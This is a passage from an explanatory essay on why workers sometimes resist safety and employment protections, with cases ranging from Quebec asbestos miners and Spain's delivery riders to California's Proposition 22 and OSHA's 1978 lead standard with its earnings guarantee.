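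In 2018 a grand jury in Kentucky indicted eight former supervisors and safety officials of another company, Armstrong Coal. It accused them of taking pumps off miners before the shift ended, running the pumps in clean air, giving them to miners in less dusty jobs, and inventing results. These were allegations, but they describe managers arranging the fraud and miners mostly following orders.

A miner can also cheat without being told to, for example by tucking the pump under his jacket. He may worry about his bonus or his job, because a bad reading can force the company to cut less coal until it has improved the ventilation. A clean filter doesn't show whether the miner or the company decided to cheat. But the company gains much more from a false reading, since it avoids the cost of controlling the dust while the miner still has to breathe it. Miners who go along with the fraud are therefore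 more likely to resemble Carl, the trucker who says what his employer wants to hear, than Ann, who would rather have the money.

Employers have also influenced whom the law blames. In the early twentieth century, most Americans who dug coal by hand were paid by the ton. They had to prop up the roof over their heads but usually earned nothing for that time, so, like our roofer, they lost income by protecting themselves. State mining laws imposed duties on both miners and managers. The economic historian Price Fishback found that large coal companies pressed states to enforce these laws more against workers than against managers. Old records of miners breaking safety rules may therefore reflect whom the inspectors pursued more than who caused the danger.

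### Hiding tuberculosis in Zambia

Miners sometimes hide illness themselves. In a survey of Zambian mineworkers, 76.9 percent said they would not tell a supervisor if they had tuberculosis, a diagnosis that barred a man from mining.

Tuberculosis is infectious, and drugs can usually cure it, so the sick man and everyone working beside him would be safer if he reported it. But a ban on sick miners works only if someone finds out who is sick, and it gives a miner who expects to lose his trade a strong reason to say nothing. The survey measured what miners said they would do, and some may have feared gossip more than dismissal. American coal miners with early black lung have less to lose by reporting it, because they can move to a less dusty job without a pay cut.

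These miners may still have supported controlling tuberculosis. A miner could want his sick colleagues removed and still hide his own cough, like the roofer who votes for the harness rule but unclips his harness.

### Quebec's strikes over dust

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders and manufacturers once used widely. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Quebec's mines, around Thetford Mines and the town of Asbestos, produced chrysotile, or white asbestos.

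Miners there also doubted dust measurements. Marier (2016), in *De la grève de l'amiante au lobby pro-chrysotile*, reports that in 1976 the union at the Jeffrey mine in Asbestos accused the owner, Johns-Manville, of slowing its machines when inspectors announced a visit. A year earlier, a filmmaker making a documentary defending the industry told the company he had needed more than an hour to clear the visible dust from the bagging unit before he could film it. Marier campaigned against asbestos for seven years before writing this history, but she worked from the unions' archives and interviewed former union men who still defend asbestos.

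The miners' most famous strike began in February 1949. Their union federation had made dust removal its top contract demand. In January a Montreal newspaper had described asbestosis in French, and many miners recognised symptoms that company doctors had told them were unimportant. The union handed out copies. About 5,000 miners struck illegally, and most stayed out for four and a half months. They won a raise but nothing on dust. An arbitration board decided that the companies had done everything humanly possible and that asbestosis hardly existed in Quebec.

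By 1975 three rival union confederations represented the miners. The CSN represented most of those around Thetford Mines. The FTQ represented two mines there through the United Steelworkers, which later defended mine inspections and ladder rules in the United States. The CSD represented the Jeffrey mine. The CSN had invited a New York team led by Irving Selikoff, a leading researcher on asbestos disease, to examine its members. It was the first examination of Quebec's asbestos miners that the companies did not control. The team found lung damage in 596 of the 995 miners it examined.

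The CSN and the Steelworkers struck together that March and stayed out for seven months. One of the CSN's demands was that miners could stop work on full pay whenever the dust exceeded the legal limit. But the CSN's strike director recalled that although members wanted the mills cleaned up, they cared more about wages, because they had again become the worst-paid miners in Canada. The Steelworkers' local leader said that his members struck mainly over pay. One of their employers was already building a cleaner mill, and the other had a fairly new one.

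The miners won a raise of 43.6 percent over two years, but about 40 percent voted against returning to work. The strike director attributed this to what they had learned about their lungs. A government inquiry followed, then a legal dust limit in 1978 and a new workplace safety law in 1979.

The mines got cleaner. At the dustiest spots in one mill, the fibre count fell from 9.3 per cubic centimetre of air in 1973 to 1.2 in 1980. Those figures come from a union official who was trying to convince an audience that asbestos could be controlled, but former miners from other companies also remember a big improvement. One recalled that before 1975 he couldn't recognise a man 20 feet away.

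### From fighting the dust to promoting asbestos

While Quebec's miners were cleaning up their workplaces, other countries were starting to ban asbestos. Denmark banned asbestos insulation in 1972. Scandinavian and Dutch unions then tried to persuade the international metalworkers' federation to support a general ban, but the Steelworkers resisted. Their international secretary argued that unions had always fought to control dangerous substances, not to abolish them, and that nobody knew whether the substitutes were safer. He pointed out that his union had 10,000 Canadian members who mined or processed asbestos, and said that losing a job for safety was different from losing it to irresponsible slogans.

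The federation consulted Selikoff, who recommended strict control rather than a ban. He came to regret this before he died in 1992. In 1980 the federation considered a policy under which employers would have to stop using asbestos if they couldn't keep exposure below 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre, a twentieth of Quebec's limit. According to its text, losing these jobs would be a tragedy for the miners, but asbestos would injure millions of people.

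Miners then began to lose their jobs as asbestos bans spread and the economy went into recession. At the Jeffrey mine in 1983, CSD members accepted a two-year wage freeze and gave up their cost-of-living payments so that 300 laid-off colleagues could return (figures from Marier). That October, all three confederations joined local mayors and businesspeople on a committee to promote asbestos.

| Year | Jobs in Quebec's asbestos mines | What the unions were doing |
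|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 6,547 | Preparing the strike over pay and dust |
| 1979 | 6,826 | Steelworkers opposing a ban abroad |
| 1983 | 3,379 | All three confederations promoting asbestos |
| 2011 | Last mines closing | CSN turning against asbestos, FTQ and CSD still defending it |

The unions argued that asbestos was safe if handled carefully. They had fought for careful handling themselves, so they weren't simply repeating the industry's line. They had never asked for the mines to close, even in 1975. But they judged success mainly by visible dust and asbestosis. Cancer from asbestos can take decades to appear, so a clean mill in 1980 didn't prove that its workers were safe. When Marier interviewed the old union men more than 30 years later, they still talked about asbestosis and hardly mentioned cancer.

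Control was also much less effective outside the mines. In the late 1990s, public health researchers found that seven of 29 Quebec plants making asbestos products exceeded the legal limits. When the Steelworkers struck a Montreal pipe factory in 1978, with a picket sign that read "Asbestos kills," 122 of the 400 workers there had officially recognised asbestosis.

Some union leaders went well beyond defending safe use. Clément Godbout, who led the Steelworkers in Quebec and later the FTQ, joined the board of the industry-backed Asbestos Institute in 1984 and eventually became the institute's president. In the mid-1990s he opposed a stricter federal limit on asbestos dust because it would show the world that asbestos was dangerous. According to a former CSN adviser, he had also complained to the CSN's president when CSN members refused to repair a ship full of asbestos. Few of the miners had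 such close ties to the industry. One miner who had helped represent them at an international conference in Geneva said of asbestos, "We worked against it and we worked for it," and explained that the miners wanted to keep their jobs.

### Did the unions follow the jobs or the science?

The CSN announced its change of position in March 2011. Its president, Claudette Carbonneau, said that if Quebec couldn't prevent these deaths, it was hard to claim that developing countries could use asbestos safely (IndustriALL's *Québec Labour Federation CSN Takes Heroic, Historic Stand on Asbestos* (2011)). According to Canadian HR Reporter, the CSN had reviewed recent research and cited the World Health Organization's finding that no level of asbestos dust is known to be free of cancer risk. It also began talks with other unions about a transition programme for the remaining asbestos workers.

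But in 1975 the CSN's own study had already found damage in three-fifths of the miners examined. In 1997 the CSN still signed a joint statement with the other two confederations in defence of safe use. It lost its last miners' union that same year, when a mine closed for good and laid off 300 members. By 2011 it could oppose asbestos without voting to end its own members' mining jobs. It had members in construction, and ConstructConnect reports that the CSN changed sides partly because of the danger to building and repair workers.

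Lost jobs can't be the whole explanation either. The Steelworkers started fighting a ban when employment was close to its peak, and their two mines near Thetford had hardly shrunk by 1983, so they were reacting to a threat to future jobs. The CSN, whose members suffered much heavier job losses, was more divided, and some of its staff had opposed asbestos for years. It also waited 14 years after losing its last miners' union, which suggests that jobs weren't all that had held it back.

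The evidence gave the CSN a reason to change, and having no miners left made changing much easier. The FTQ and CSD had access to the same research but represented miners until the end. They still hadn't changed position by 2016, four years after the last mine closed. Pride and hope may both explain some of this. In a 1983 survey of laid-off miners, 61 percent expected the industry to recover, and one of the men Marier interviewed had believed until recently that the mines would reopen.

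### Builders who wanted the mine shut

In November 2010 British Columbia's construction unions, whose council represented more than 35,000 workers, asked Quebec's premier to close the Jeffrey mine permanently. He was considering a C$58 million loan guarantee to expand it. Retired union members were dying of cancer from asbestos they had handled decades earlier, and a university study predicted that asbestos cancers would kill 1,500 people in British Columbia within five years (BC Building Trades Council's *BC Construction unions urge Quebec Premier Jean Charest to permanently close Jeffrey* (2010)).

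The builders said they supported mining in general but that asbestos was different. Both groups had breathed the dust, but a builder can insulate a house with something else and earn the same wage, while an asbestos miner has nothing else to mine. The Steelworkers union was similarly divided. In 1986 members from Ontario wanted Canada's main labour federation to call for a ban, but Godbout persuaded the federation to endorse safe use instead.

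### The treaty on hazardous exports

The same argument has continued internationally over the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. If governments list a chemical under the treaty, exporters can still ship it, but only with the importing country's informed consent.

The treaty's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile in 2005. Governments then failed to agree to list it at nine meetings in a row from 2006 to 2023, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*. They failed again in 2025. They have agreed that chrysotile meets all the criteria, but listing requires consensus, so a single country can block it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025)).

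Canada was among the countries that blocked it in June 2011 (Insurance Journal (2011)). That week, a speaker defending the government's position told Parliament that an international union movement for chrysotile, representing hundreds of thousands of workers, agreed that it could be used safely (openparliament.ca (2011)). LEF's *ITUC calls for asbestos trade crackdown* notes that Canada announced in 2012, once its last mines had stopped production, that it would support listing. By then Canada had no asbestos industry left to protect, and the science had changed little since the year before.

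Other producing countries took over, and in 2019 a Moscow-based union alliance thanked ten governments, including those of Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, for keeping chrysotile off the list. It warned that a ban would cause unemployment and poverty, and said that workers had held rallies during the meeting (International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile"'s *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019)). The meeting was not about a ban, but miners might still reasonably fear that a formal warning would reduce sales, though this means fearing that customers will refuse to buy chrysotile once they know the risks.

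Critics dispute how far these unions speak for miners. One quoted in Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, calls them "phony" and says the industry pays for them. *Can the Rotterdam Convention be Saved?*, from the campaign website RightOnCanada, lists the alliance's representative among 15 asbestos lobby organisations that joined a working group on the treaty's future. Godbout was another of the lobby's members. Industry money would be a good reason to doubt the alliance's independence, but it wouldn't prove that Russian or Kazakh miners disagree with the alliance. Quebec's miners defended asbestos through real unions that had fought their employers for decades.

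Most of the world's unions, however, support listing asbestos, including the International Trade Union Confederation. In 2017 the Confederation backed a proposal from 12 African governments to let a three-quarters majority decide when consensus fails, but supporters of asbestos blocked that too. In 2023 Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan opposed listing (Kazan-Allen, in *UN Convention Defiled*). A proposal that year to create a separate list for chemicals on which governments could not reach consensus narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Governments expect to meet next in Panama City in April 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

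### Why closure threats work

Asbestos miners feared that foreign governments would destroy their market. More often, employers themselves threaten closure, which critics call job blackmail.

The Bunker Hill smelter in Kellogg, Idaho, was the main employer in its valley. In 1978 OSHA set a strict limit on lead in workplace air to protect workers from poisoning. Faced with closure, the workers who breathed the lead asked for the smelter to be exempted. The owner announced in 1981 that it would close the smelter, and about 2,000 people lost their jobs. Metal prices had fallen sharply by then, so it is hard to know how much the safety and pollution rules contributed. Whatever the cause, the workers could see that the smelter might close, and giving up the lead limit was one of the few ways they could offer to reduce its costs.

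Richard Kazis and Richard Grossman argued in their 1982 book *Fear at Work* that most such threats are empty. They cited a US Environmental Protection Agency count of 36,611 workers who had lost their jobs because of environmental rules over ten years. That is under 4,000 a year in a national workforce of about 100 million. They thought even this figure was too high, because many of those workers soon got their jobs back and others had lost them for different reasons. According to another study, pollution control created 524,000 jobs between 1970 and 1978 (Bello 1983, in *Beyond the Myths of Environmental Regulation*).

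Kazis and Grossman worked for a group called Environmentalists for Full Employment, so they were not neutral, but the gap between the two numbers is large. It does little for a smelter worker in Kellogg, though, because the new jobs may be in another state or may go to engineers. Kazis and Grossman partly accepted this, and urged environmentalists to include compensation and new work for anyone their proposals displaced.

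A threat to close can also work even if the employer probably won't carry it out. Suppose a lead limit lowers a smelter worker's yearly risk of death by 10 in 100,000. At $13 million per life, that is worth $1,300 a year to him, or $13,000 over ten years. If the smelter closed, he would lose $80,000 in wages and in the value of his house, since few people want to buy a house in a town without jobs. He is therefore better off without the limit if he thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that it will close the smelter. His employer can turn him against the limit without convincing him that closure is likely. The fewer other jobs there are nearby, the more he would lose, and the smaller the chance of closure needed to make him oppose the limit.

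East Broughton, a village near Thetford Mines, shows both the power and the limits of such a threat. Its miners breathed some of the worst dust in Quebec, and the newspaper report that helped start the 1949 strike was about them. Yet they were the only group of asbestos miners who stayed at work. The village had one large employer, and the deputy mayor wrote to Canada's prime minister that August that the company was threatening to close. Having a single employer didn't always prevent a strike. Johns-Manville also dominated the town of Asbestos, where the miners walked out first. In 1975 the East Broughton miners finally joined a strike over pay and dust and stayed out for seven months, and the company kept the mine open until 1986.

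## Gig workers who marched against employee status

In early 2021, food delivery riders in Spain marched against a government plan to make them employees by law. Unlike Quebec's miners, who struck against employers that owed them a safe workplace, the riders did not want an employer. Vieira (2023), in *The Unbearable Precarity of Pursuing Freedom*, called it somewhat surprising that the protesters were the people the government said it was protecting.

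### Why employment status matters for safety

A worker's employment status is their legal classification as an employee or as self-employed. Among other things, it determines who pays for a rider's injury cover. *La protección jurídico-laboral de los "riders"* (2021) explains that in Spain an employer pays most of an employee's social security contributions, while a self-employed rider pays his own.

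Employment status also determines who has to prevent accidents. Employers, for example, must limit their employees' working hours. *Análisis de la presión política y social de las plataformas de reparto* (2022), a report by UGT, one of Spain's two biggest unions, says the delivery company Glovo let its self-employed riders work 13 hours a day without a break until September 2020.

Since 2023 Spain has also banned outdoor work in dangerous heat unless workers have adequate protection. In 2026 Catalonia's labour inspectorate opened a case against Glovo for continuing deliveries during a red heat alert, and the company could be fined up to €49,180 (Qué!'s *Las claves del expediente a Glovo* (2026)). If the riders had still been self-employed, Glovo could have argued that they were responsible for their own safety.

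The riders with the least protection worked under other people's names. A Spaniard with the right to work would open an account and rent it to a migrant without a permit. The migrant paid no contributions and had no cover of his own. In May 2019 a cleaning truck killed a 22-year-old Nepali rider who was renting an account, and his death drew attention to the practice (Montañés Grado, Bergua Amores and Minguijón, 2026, in *The Spanish Rider Law*).

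### What the riders feared losing

Riders mostly talked about their hours. Manzurul Hoque, a 19-year-old from Bangladesh, said that he and his colleagues could work twice as much when their rent went up, and that nobody could tell them not to (Reuters, *Spain's food delivery riders split over law aimed at regulating gig economy*, 2021).

Many also worked for several apps. One rider wrote in a chat group that he combined Shargo, Amazon and Glovo during the week, then Glovo and Deliveroo at weekends. Combining apps is much harder when an employer sets the shifts.

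They also had reason to worry about pay. In November 2020 somebody leaked the employment terms at Just Eat, then the only platform that employed riders directly. According to Montañés Grado and colleagues, its riders worked 15 hours a week at €6.56 an hour before tax, and could earn at most €560 a month with overtime.

Migrants without permits could lose the work altogether. Daniel Gutiérrez, a former courier who founded the campaign group Riders X Derechos ("Riders for Rights"), estimated that about half of Spain's couriers used borrowed accounts and gave the account owners a fifth to a quarter of their earnings (BusinessLIVE's *Spain's casual workers chide gig economy law*). UGT reports a similar share, but both figures are guesses by people in the trade.

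Suppose a migrant earns €1,200 a month on a rented account and keeps €900 after paying the owner €300. If the platform has to employ its riders, it will ask for a work permit, and he may earn nothing. But a student who delivers food between classes might prefer a contract with sick pay.

### What the marches demanded

Riders X Derechos grew out of protests in 2017, when Deliveroo, a British delivery company, stopped guaranteeing its riders a minimum amount. The group wanted employee rights. Deliveroo disconnected its leaders from the app, and according to UGT, a court in Barcelona later found that the company had violated their right to organise and strike.

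Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, met the group in late May 2020 and announced that she would regulate the sector. A month later, riders who opposed employee status held their first march under the slogan *Sí soy autónomo* ("Yes, I am self-employed"). In September the Supreme Court ruled that a Glovo rider was an employee. Repartidores Unidos ("Couriers United"), a loose movement to keep self-employment, organised protests in 35 cities that November.

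The two camps still agreed about pay. In January 2021 both supported a rally outside Glovo's headquarters in Barcelona, where riders demanded that the base rate, which had fallen to €1.30 per order, return to €2.80.

In early February, opponents of the law demonstrated in a dozen or so cities. In Palma, about 50 riders rode to the national government's offices, and their spokeswoman said they wanted to remain "digital self-employed with some small improvements" (Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Delivery riders protest against change to working conditions*).

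Reports of the next march, on March 3, contradict each other. An Associated Press story reported more than 2,000 riders in at least ten cities. The Independent's version, *Spanish food delivery workers march for law on their status*, said they were urging the government to pass a promised law that would let them choose their status. MarketBeat (2021) ran the same story under a headline saying riders wanted the right to be self-employed.

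The marchers disliked the bill because it gave couriers no choice of employment status. Montañés Grado and colleagues identify the organisers of the Madrid march as riders who supported self-employment. The union UGT, which fought these riders bitterly, also describes their whole campaign as one in support of self-employment.

The marchers did not reject all protection. One call to demonstrate asked for guaranteed hourly pay, limits on the number of riders, extra pay in bad weather and wider insurance. The union UGT dismisses such proposals as employee benefits for people who would still pay their own social security. But the proposals show that many riders objected mainly to the employment contract and its fixed hours.

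The government adopted the Rider Law by decree on May 11, 2021. From August 12, the law presumed that couriers working through digital platforms were employees, and it gave unions a right to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. Repartidores Unidos and another association, APRA, protested on the day of the decree and predicted that more than 15,000 riders would lose their work (Diari del Treball). Many riders who wanted employment called the law insufficient and didn't trust the companies to obey it (La Marea's *Ley Rider* (2021)).

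### Did the platforms create their own supporters?

UGT argues that the platforms built the movement that opposed the law. Its report is partisan, and a courier whom Deliveroo had disconnected from its platform co-wrote it. But it draws on recordings and court testimony as well as rumour.

Its best evidence concerns AsoRiders, an association of self-employed Deliveroo riders. In 2017 the head of Deliveroo in Spain told protest leaders, in a meeting one of them recorded, that the company might negotiate with some kind of association but could not accept a business model that would force it to close. AsoRiders appeared the following year. Deliveroo's office staff phoned riders to recruit them, promising more hours, and holidays that wouldn't count against them. Deliveroo also deducted the membership fee from riders' earnings, and a member testified in court that the association met in the company's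 offices.

The link between Glovo and Repartidores Unidos is weaker. The movement's founder had coordinated Glovo's night riders in central Madrid. In 2019 he attended a meeting where a Glovo co-founder said the company had lost the "cultural battle" and wanted riders to defend its model. UGT infers that he then carried out Glovo's plan. That is plausible, but he may have agreed with Glovo for his own reasons. Brave New Europe's *Glovo riders protest and picket in Barcelona against "inhuman" competitive pay system* also says that Glovo helped such groups emerge, but gives no evidence of its own.

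Glovo encouraged riders to organise. In November 2020 two executives held video meetings with them, and about 500 riders attended the first. According to the transcript in Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia 145/2021, de 21 de junio de 2021* (2021), the co-founder told riders to join together and talk to the existing groups, because the government would listen more if there were more of them. UGT sued over the meetings. The court confirmed that they took place and what they were for, but dismissed the case, finding that attendance was voluntary, that Glovo had threatened nobody, and that a company may try to persuade its riders that self-employment suits them better.

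Riders also had reasons to keep quiet. UGT says that opponents of the law published its Glovo delegate's home address, threatened to kill him, and beat him up while he was working. Montañés Grado, who rode for Glovo and read riders' chat groups, nevertheless found many who defended self-employment without defending the company. One wrote that he was never in favour of any company and that Glovo should pay more if it wanted more riders at weekends.

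### How the platforms responded

Each platform found a different answer to the law.

| Company | Response to the Rider Law |
|---|---|
| Deliveroo | Left Spain in November 2021, with more than 3,000 riders losing work |
| Glovo | Planned to hire 2,000 of about 12,000 riders and kept the rest self-employed |
| Uber Eats | Used subcontractors that employed the riders, then partly returned to self-employment in late 2022 |
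| Stuart | Promised to hire a large part of its fleet directly |
| Just Eat | Signed an agreement with the unions in December 2021 and employed all its riders directly by the end of 2022 |

Deliveroo left Spain partly because of the riders' law and partly because it had a small share of the market there (Social Europe's *Platforms put a spoke in the wheels of Spain's 'riders' law'*).

To make its riders look more independent, Glovo let them log in whenever they liked and choose a multiplier between 0.7 and 1.3 for their base rate. On a €5 order, a rider could ask for anything from €3.50 to €6.50. But if everyone asked for €6.50, a rider who asked for €5 could expect to get more orders, and the others would have to lower their prices too. Schelling's hockey players faced the same problem with helmets. The union CCOO said that members who chose 1.3 stopped receiving orders, which Glovo denied.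 Hundreds of riders in Barcelona protested for four consecutive days, and Gutiérrez's group tried to agree on a minimum price but doubted that riders would keep to it.

Uber Eats went back to using self-employed riders partly because Glovo had never stopped. According to Vieira (2025), in *An incomplete double movement*, Uber Eats regarded Glovo's refusal to comply as unlawful competition. Several of Uber Eats' subcontractors then closed or cut their riders' hours. When some companies obey a law and their biggest competitor does not, the companies that obey can become bad places to work.

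### Glovo gives in

By January 2023, Spain had fined Glovo more than €200 million for treating its riders as self-employed (VIA Empresa's *Glovo, tres anys de turbulències* (2026)), and the authorities later demanded €450 million in fines and unpaid contributions. Parliament had also made false self-employment a crime in 2022. One day before its chief executive testified in a criminal case about false self-employment, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders. He called the timing a coincidence (EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws*).

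The change took effect in 2025, and Glovo directly employed more than 14,000 riders that year. In March 2026 it announced 750 layoffs affecting about 60 cities, which it called necessary to avoid closure. Riders responded on April 24 with a three-day partial strike. The union CCOO wanted the layoffs withdrawn, an end to punishments without due process, and a collective agreement (teleSUR's *Spain* (2026)).

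The disputes have continued. In August, Economía Digital's *La IA pasa factura al sector del delivery* (2026) reported that Glovo was dismissing 436 people, and put job losses across the delivery business at nearly 4,000 that year. Its headline gave AI as the cause, not the Rider Law. In October, Glovo workers in Vigo called strikes for two weekends over pay and conditions (El Español, *Huelga de los trabajadores de Glovo en Vigo para reclamar mejoras laborales*, 2026).

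The labour ministry has consulted on extending the law to all platform work, to comply with a European directive by its deadline of December 2, 2026 (RTVE, *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación de la Ley*, 2026).

### Whose forecast came true?

The riders who marched expected employee status to bring low pay, less freedom and temporary contracts. The best check on those expectations is Vieira's 36 interviews with riders, dispatchers, union leaders and inspectors, carried out between July 2022 and January 2024. The riders he interviewed worked for Just Eat and Uber Eats, the two platforms that had moved to an employment model. He recruited them partly through one another, so they aren't a representative sample.

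The protesters were right that employee status would reduce their freedom. Employed riders had rotating shifts and said weekend work was practically compulsory. Dispatchers tracked them by GPS and phoned if they took an unexpected street. A Just Eat rider had to ask permission to use a restaurant toilet.

The marchers were partly right about pay. Riders now had a fixed wage and paid holidays, but many had short contracts. One rider said that without good performance figures, a Just Eat rider would stay on 16 hours a week and €500 a month. Changing shifts made it hard to take a second job. When Uber Eats' subcontractors cut hours, many riders wondered whether they had been better off self-employed. Students, who wanted part-time work anyway, were happier.

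The gig workers who marched against employee status were wrong to expect temporary contracts. Every rider Vieira interviewed had a permanent one, partly because a separate labour reform restricted temporary work.

The forecasts of mass unemployment also look badly exaggerated. Adigital, the platforms' trade association, had warned that 23,000 riders, about 80 percent of the total, would lose the chance to earn. Yet Glovo directly employed more riders in 2025 than worked for it in 2021, and CCOO says that another 20,000 work for Glovo through subcontractors. However, a headcount can't show whether these are the same people or how many hours they get, and it would not include migrants who lost a rented account. The 750 layoffs came to about 5 percent of Glovo's direct workforce, and the company had lost money for years before it employed any riders.

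The law gave riders the basic protections its supporters had promised, at least at companies that complied. Fernando García, a Glovo rider and member of Riders X Derechos, now has 30 days of holiday a year and a fixed monthly salary. But most Glovo riders waited four years for these protections. The right to examine algorithms had achieved almost nothing by January 2024, because neither the unions nor the inspectors knew how to use it.

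Employment did not remove the pressure to rush, either. It gave riders better cover after a crash but did much less to help them avoid one. Uber Eats' subcontractors expected at least two deliveries an hour and formally warned riders who fell short or refused orders without good reason. A warning usually meant a deduction from wages, and repeated warnings could lead to dismissal. At Just Eat, slow deliveries in the rain counted against a rider, and several riders said the pressure led them to break traffic rules. Most Just Eat riders also thought slow riders were less likely to get extra hours or a longer contract. Vieira found physical and mental fatigue comparable to what earlier studies had reported among self-employed couriers.

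### California's Proposition 22

In California, the companies took the question of employee status to voters. A state law known as AB5, in force since January 2020, presumed that most workers were employees. That August, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft, the two largest ride-hailing companies, to comply. Both threatened to suspend service throughout the state and were preparing to do so when an appeals court gave them more time.

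They and other app companies had already put Proposition 22 on the November ballot. It kept drivers self-employed but gave them some protections that usually come with a job, including accident insurance, help with health insurance for those who drove enough, and a limit of 12 hours a day on one app. It also guaranteed 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, so waiting didn't count, as with truckers at a warehouse. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2019 that the guarantee was worth only $5.64 an hour after waiting time and expenses. The companies disputed this.

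The companies spent roughly $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as the unions and other opponents. Around 59 percent of voters said yes, and the state's supreme court upheld the result in 2024. But most California voters had never driven for an app, so the result is weak evidence of what drivers wanted.

Surveys of drivers are more relevant, though each has problems. The campaign for Proposition 22 said that drivers preferred to stay independent by four to one. The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, found about 60 percent support for the measure among those who answered its survey. That figure is more believable, but the blog's readers chose whether to take part, and they could have supported the measure because they wanted the new benefits, disliked employment, or feared that Uber would leave.

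In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the matter, about 65 percent of American gig workers said they saw themselves as independent contractors and 28 percent as employees. But Pew asked how workers see their status, not which status they want. To learn what drivers want, a survey would have to offer employment with fixed shifts and employment with free choice of hours as separate options.

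### What flexible hours are worth

Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, measured the value of flexibility from Uber drivers' behavior. They used hourly records of when drivers worked and what they could earn to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times.

Suppose Uber pays $20 an hour. A driver would work an hour on a free evening for $10, but would need $40 to work an hour while his children are home from school. If he can choose his hours, he drives only in the evening and comes out $10 ahead. If he has to accept both hours or neither, he won't drive at all, because he would gain $10 in one and lose $20 in the other.

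The study found that drivers gained an average of about $150 a week over the lowest pay they would have accepted, or about 40 percent of their expected earnings. With less flexible schedules at the same pay, they would have gained less than half as much and cut their hours by more than two-thirds.

This large effect supports Hoque's side of the argument. One author worked for Uber and another had done so previously, which is a reason for caution but doesn't explain away the result. More importantly, the study measured the value of choosing one's hours, not of being self-employed. Drivers who had picked Uber for its flexibility would also value it more than most people do. Drivers would keep most of this benefit if a company could employ them and still let them log in when they liked. Spain's platforms mostly chose shifts instead, which made the protesters' forecast come true.

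### A workers' movement or a company campaign?

Three questions help tell them apart: who pays for the group, who decides what it asks for, and what its members tell someone independent.

AsoRiders depends on a company to collect its fees and lend it a room, so it can't easily oppose that company. Repartidores Unidos says it is funded by donations from riders. Companies openly ran the campaign for Proposition 22, though many drivers joined it. By contrast, when American owner-drivers fought electronic logs, the biggest companies in their industry were on the other side.

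Looking for demands that would cost the company money helps answer the second question. In September 2020 AsoRiders, APRA and a third association signed an agreement with the platforms that, according to UGT, blamed riders for the trade in rented accounts and excused the companies. The riders who rallied outside Glovo for a higher base rate were clearly not following the company's instructions. In California the companies wrote the proposition, so drivers could support it but not bargain over it.

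Independent surveys are the hardest evidence to find. According to UGT, Spanish platforms regularly announced that about 80 percent of riders approved of their model, whatever the question. One Deliveroo survey was supposedly anonymous but entered respondents in a draw for an Amazon voucher. Riders who depend on an app for their income may reasonably suspect that the company knows who they are.

A group can fail the first two tests and still be right about what workers want. Deliveroo paid for an argument that many riders already believed, and it is usually cheaper for companies to amplify an opinion than to invent one. The tests apply equally to groups on the other side, and to unions that ally with AI companies over data centres.

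Worker groups friendly to a company remain useful to it after riders become employees. In November 2026 the Basque union ELA accused a subcontractor for Glovo and Uber Eats of favouring a friendly union in workplace elections (El Salto, *ELA denuncia presiones en una flota externa de Glovo y Uber Eats*, 2026). Workers said they had been threatened, and had been offered protective equipment if they agreed not to stand for ELA.

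## Paying workers for what a safety rule costs them

A contractor can make up our roofer's lost pay by paying him for the time the harness takes. Some laws try to do the same for whole trades. Italy's wage fund, for example, replaces most of the pay builders lose when a heat ban stops work. In 1978 the United States went further and guaranteed lead workers their full earnings.

### Full earnings for lead workers

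Lead damages the nerves and kidneys. When OSHA issued its lead standard in November 1978, at least 800,000 American workers were breathing lead on the job. The standard cut the limit on lead in the air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Employers also had to test the blood of workers who regularly breathed air with more than 30 micrograms per cubic metre.

If a blood test showed too much lead, or a doctor found that lead was harming the worker, the employer had to move him to work away from lead or, if it had none, put him on leave. For up to 18 months it had to maintain his earnings, seniority and benefits. It could not send him back until he had recovered or the lead in his blood had fallen significantly.

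Suppose a smelter worker earns $900 a week and the only job away from lead is in the warehouse, at $700. If he is moved there, his employer has to make up the $200 a week difference, or about $15,600 over 18 months. The worker can take the blood test without risking his income, and the company has a new reason to clean the air.

The D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980) explains why OSHA wanted this guarantee. OSHA expected that even in air that met the new limit, up to 29.3 percent of workers at any given time would have blood lead above its target of 40 micrograms per 100 grams. The body excretes lead once exposure stops, and the early stages of lead disease are highly reversible, so moving a worker away from the lead in time could prevent lasting harm.

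But OSHA also found that workers were hiding their condition. They lied to doctors about their symptoms and took chelating drugs, which draw lead out of the body, without a prescription. Like the Zambian miners who would conceal tuberculosis, they feared losing their jobs or being moved to worse ones if they got a bad result.

OSHA considered making the tests compulsory, but decided that this might violate workers' privacy and religious freedom and wouldn't stop them from hiding symptoms. It also considered telling workers their results and letting them choose whether to move, but found no evidence that they would often choose health over job security.

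Workers had reason to distrust company doctors. OSHA found that many of these doctors gave chelating drugs to workers with high blood lead, a harmful practice that could keep them working in the same air. So the standard let workers get a second opinion from a doctor of their choice, at the employer's expense. If the two doctors disagreed, they could help choose a third to decide.

### The industry's lawsuit

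The Lead Industries Association argued that OSHA had no power to guarantee anyone's earnings. Congress had given coal miners a similar guarantee in 1969, but did not mention one in the OSH Act a year later. It had also dropped a clause from the 1970 bill that would, in some cases, have let workers stay away from a toxic hazard without losing wages. Opponents called the clause "strike with pay". The Act also says that it does not affect workers' compensation, the state insurance schemes that replace up to two-thirds of an injured worker's wages.

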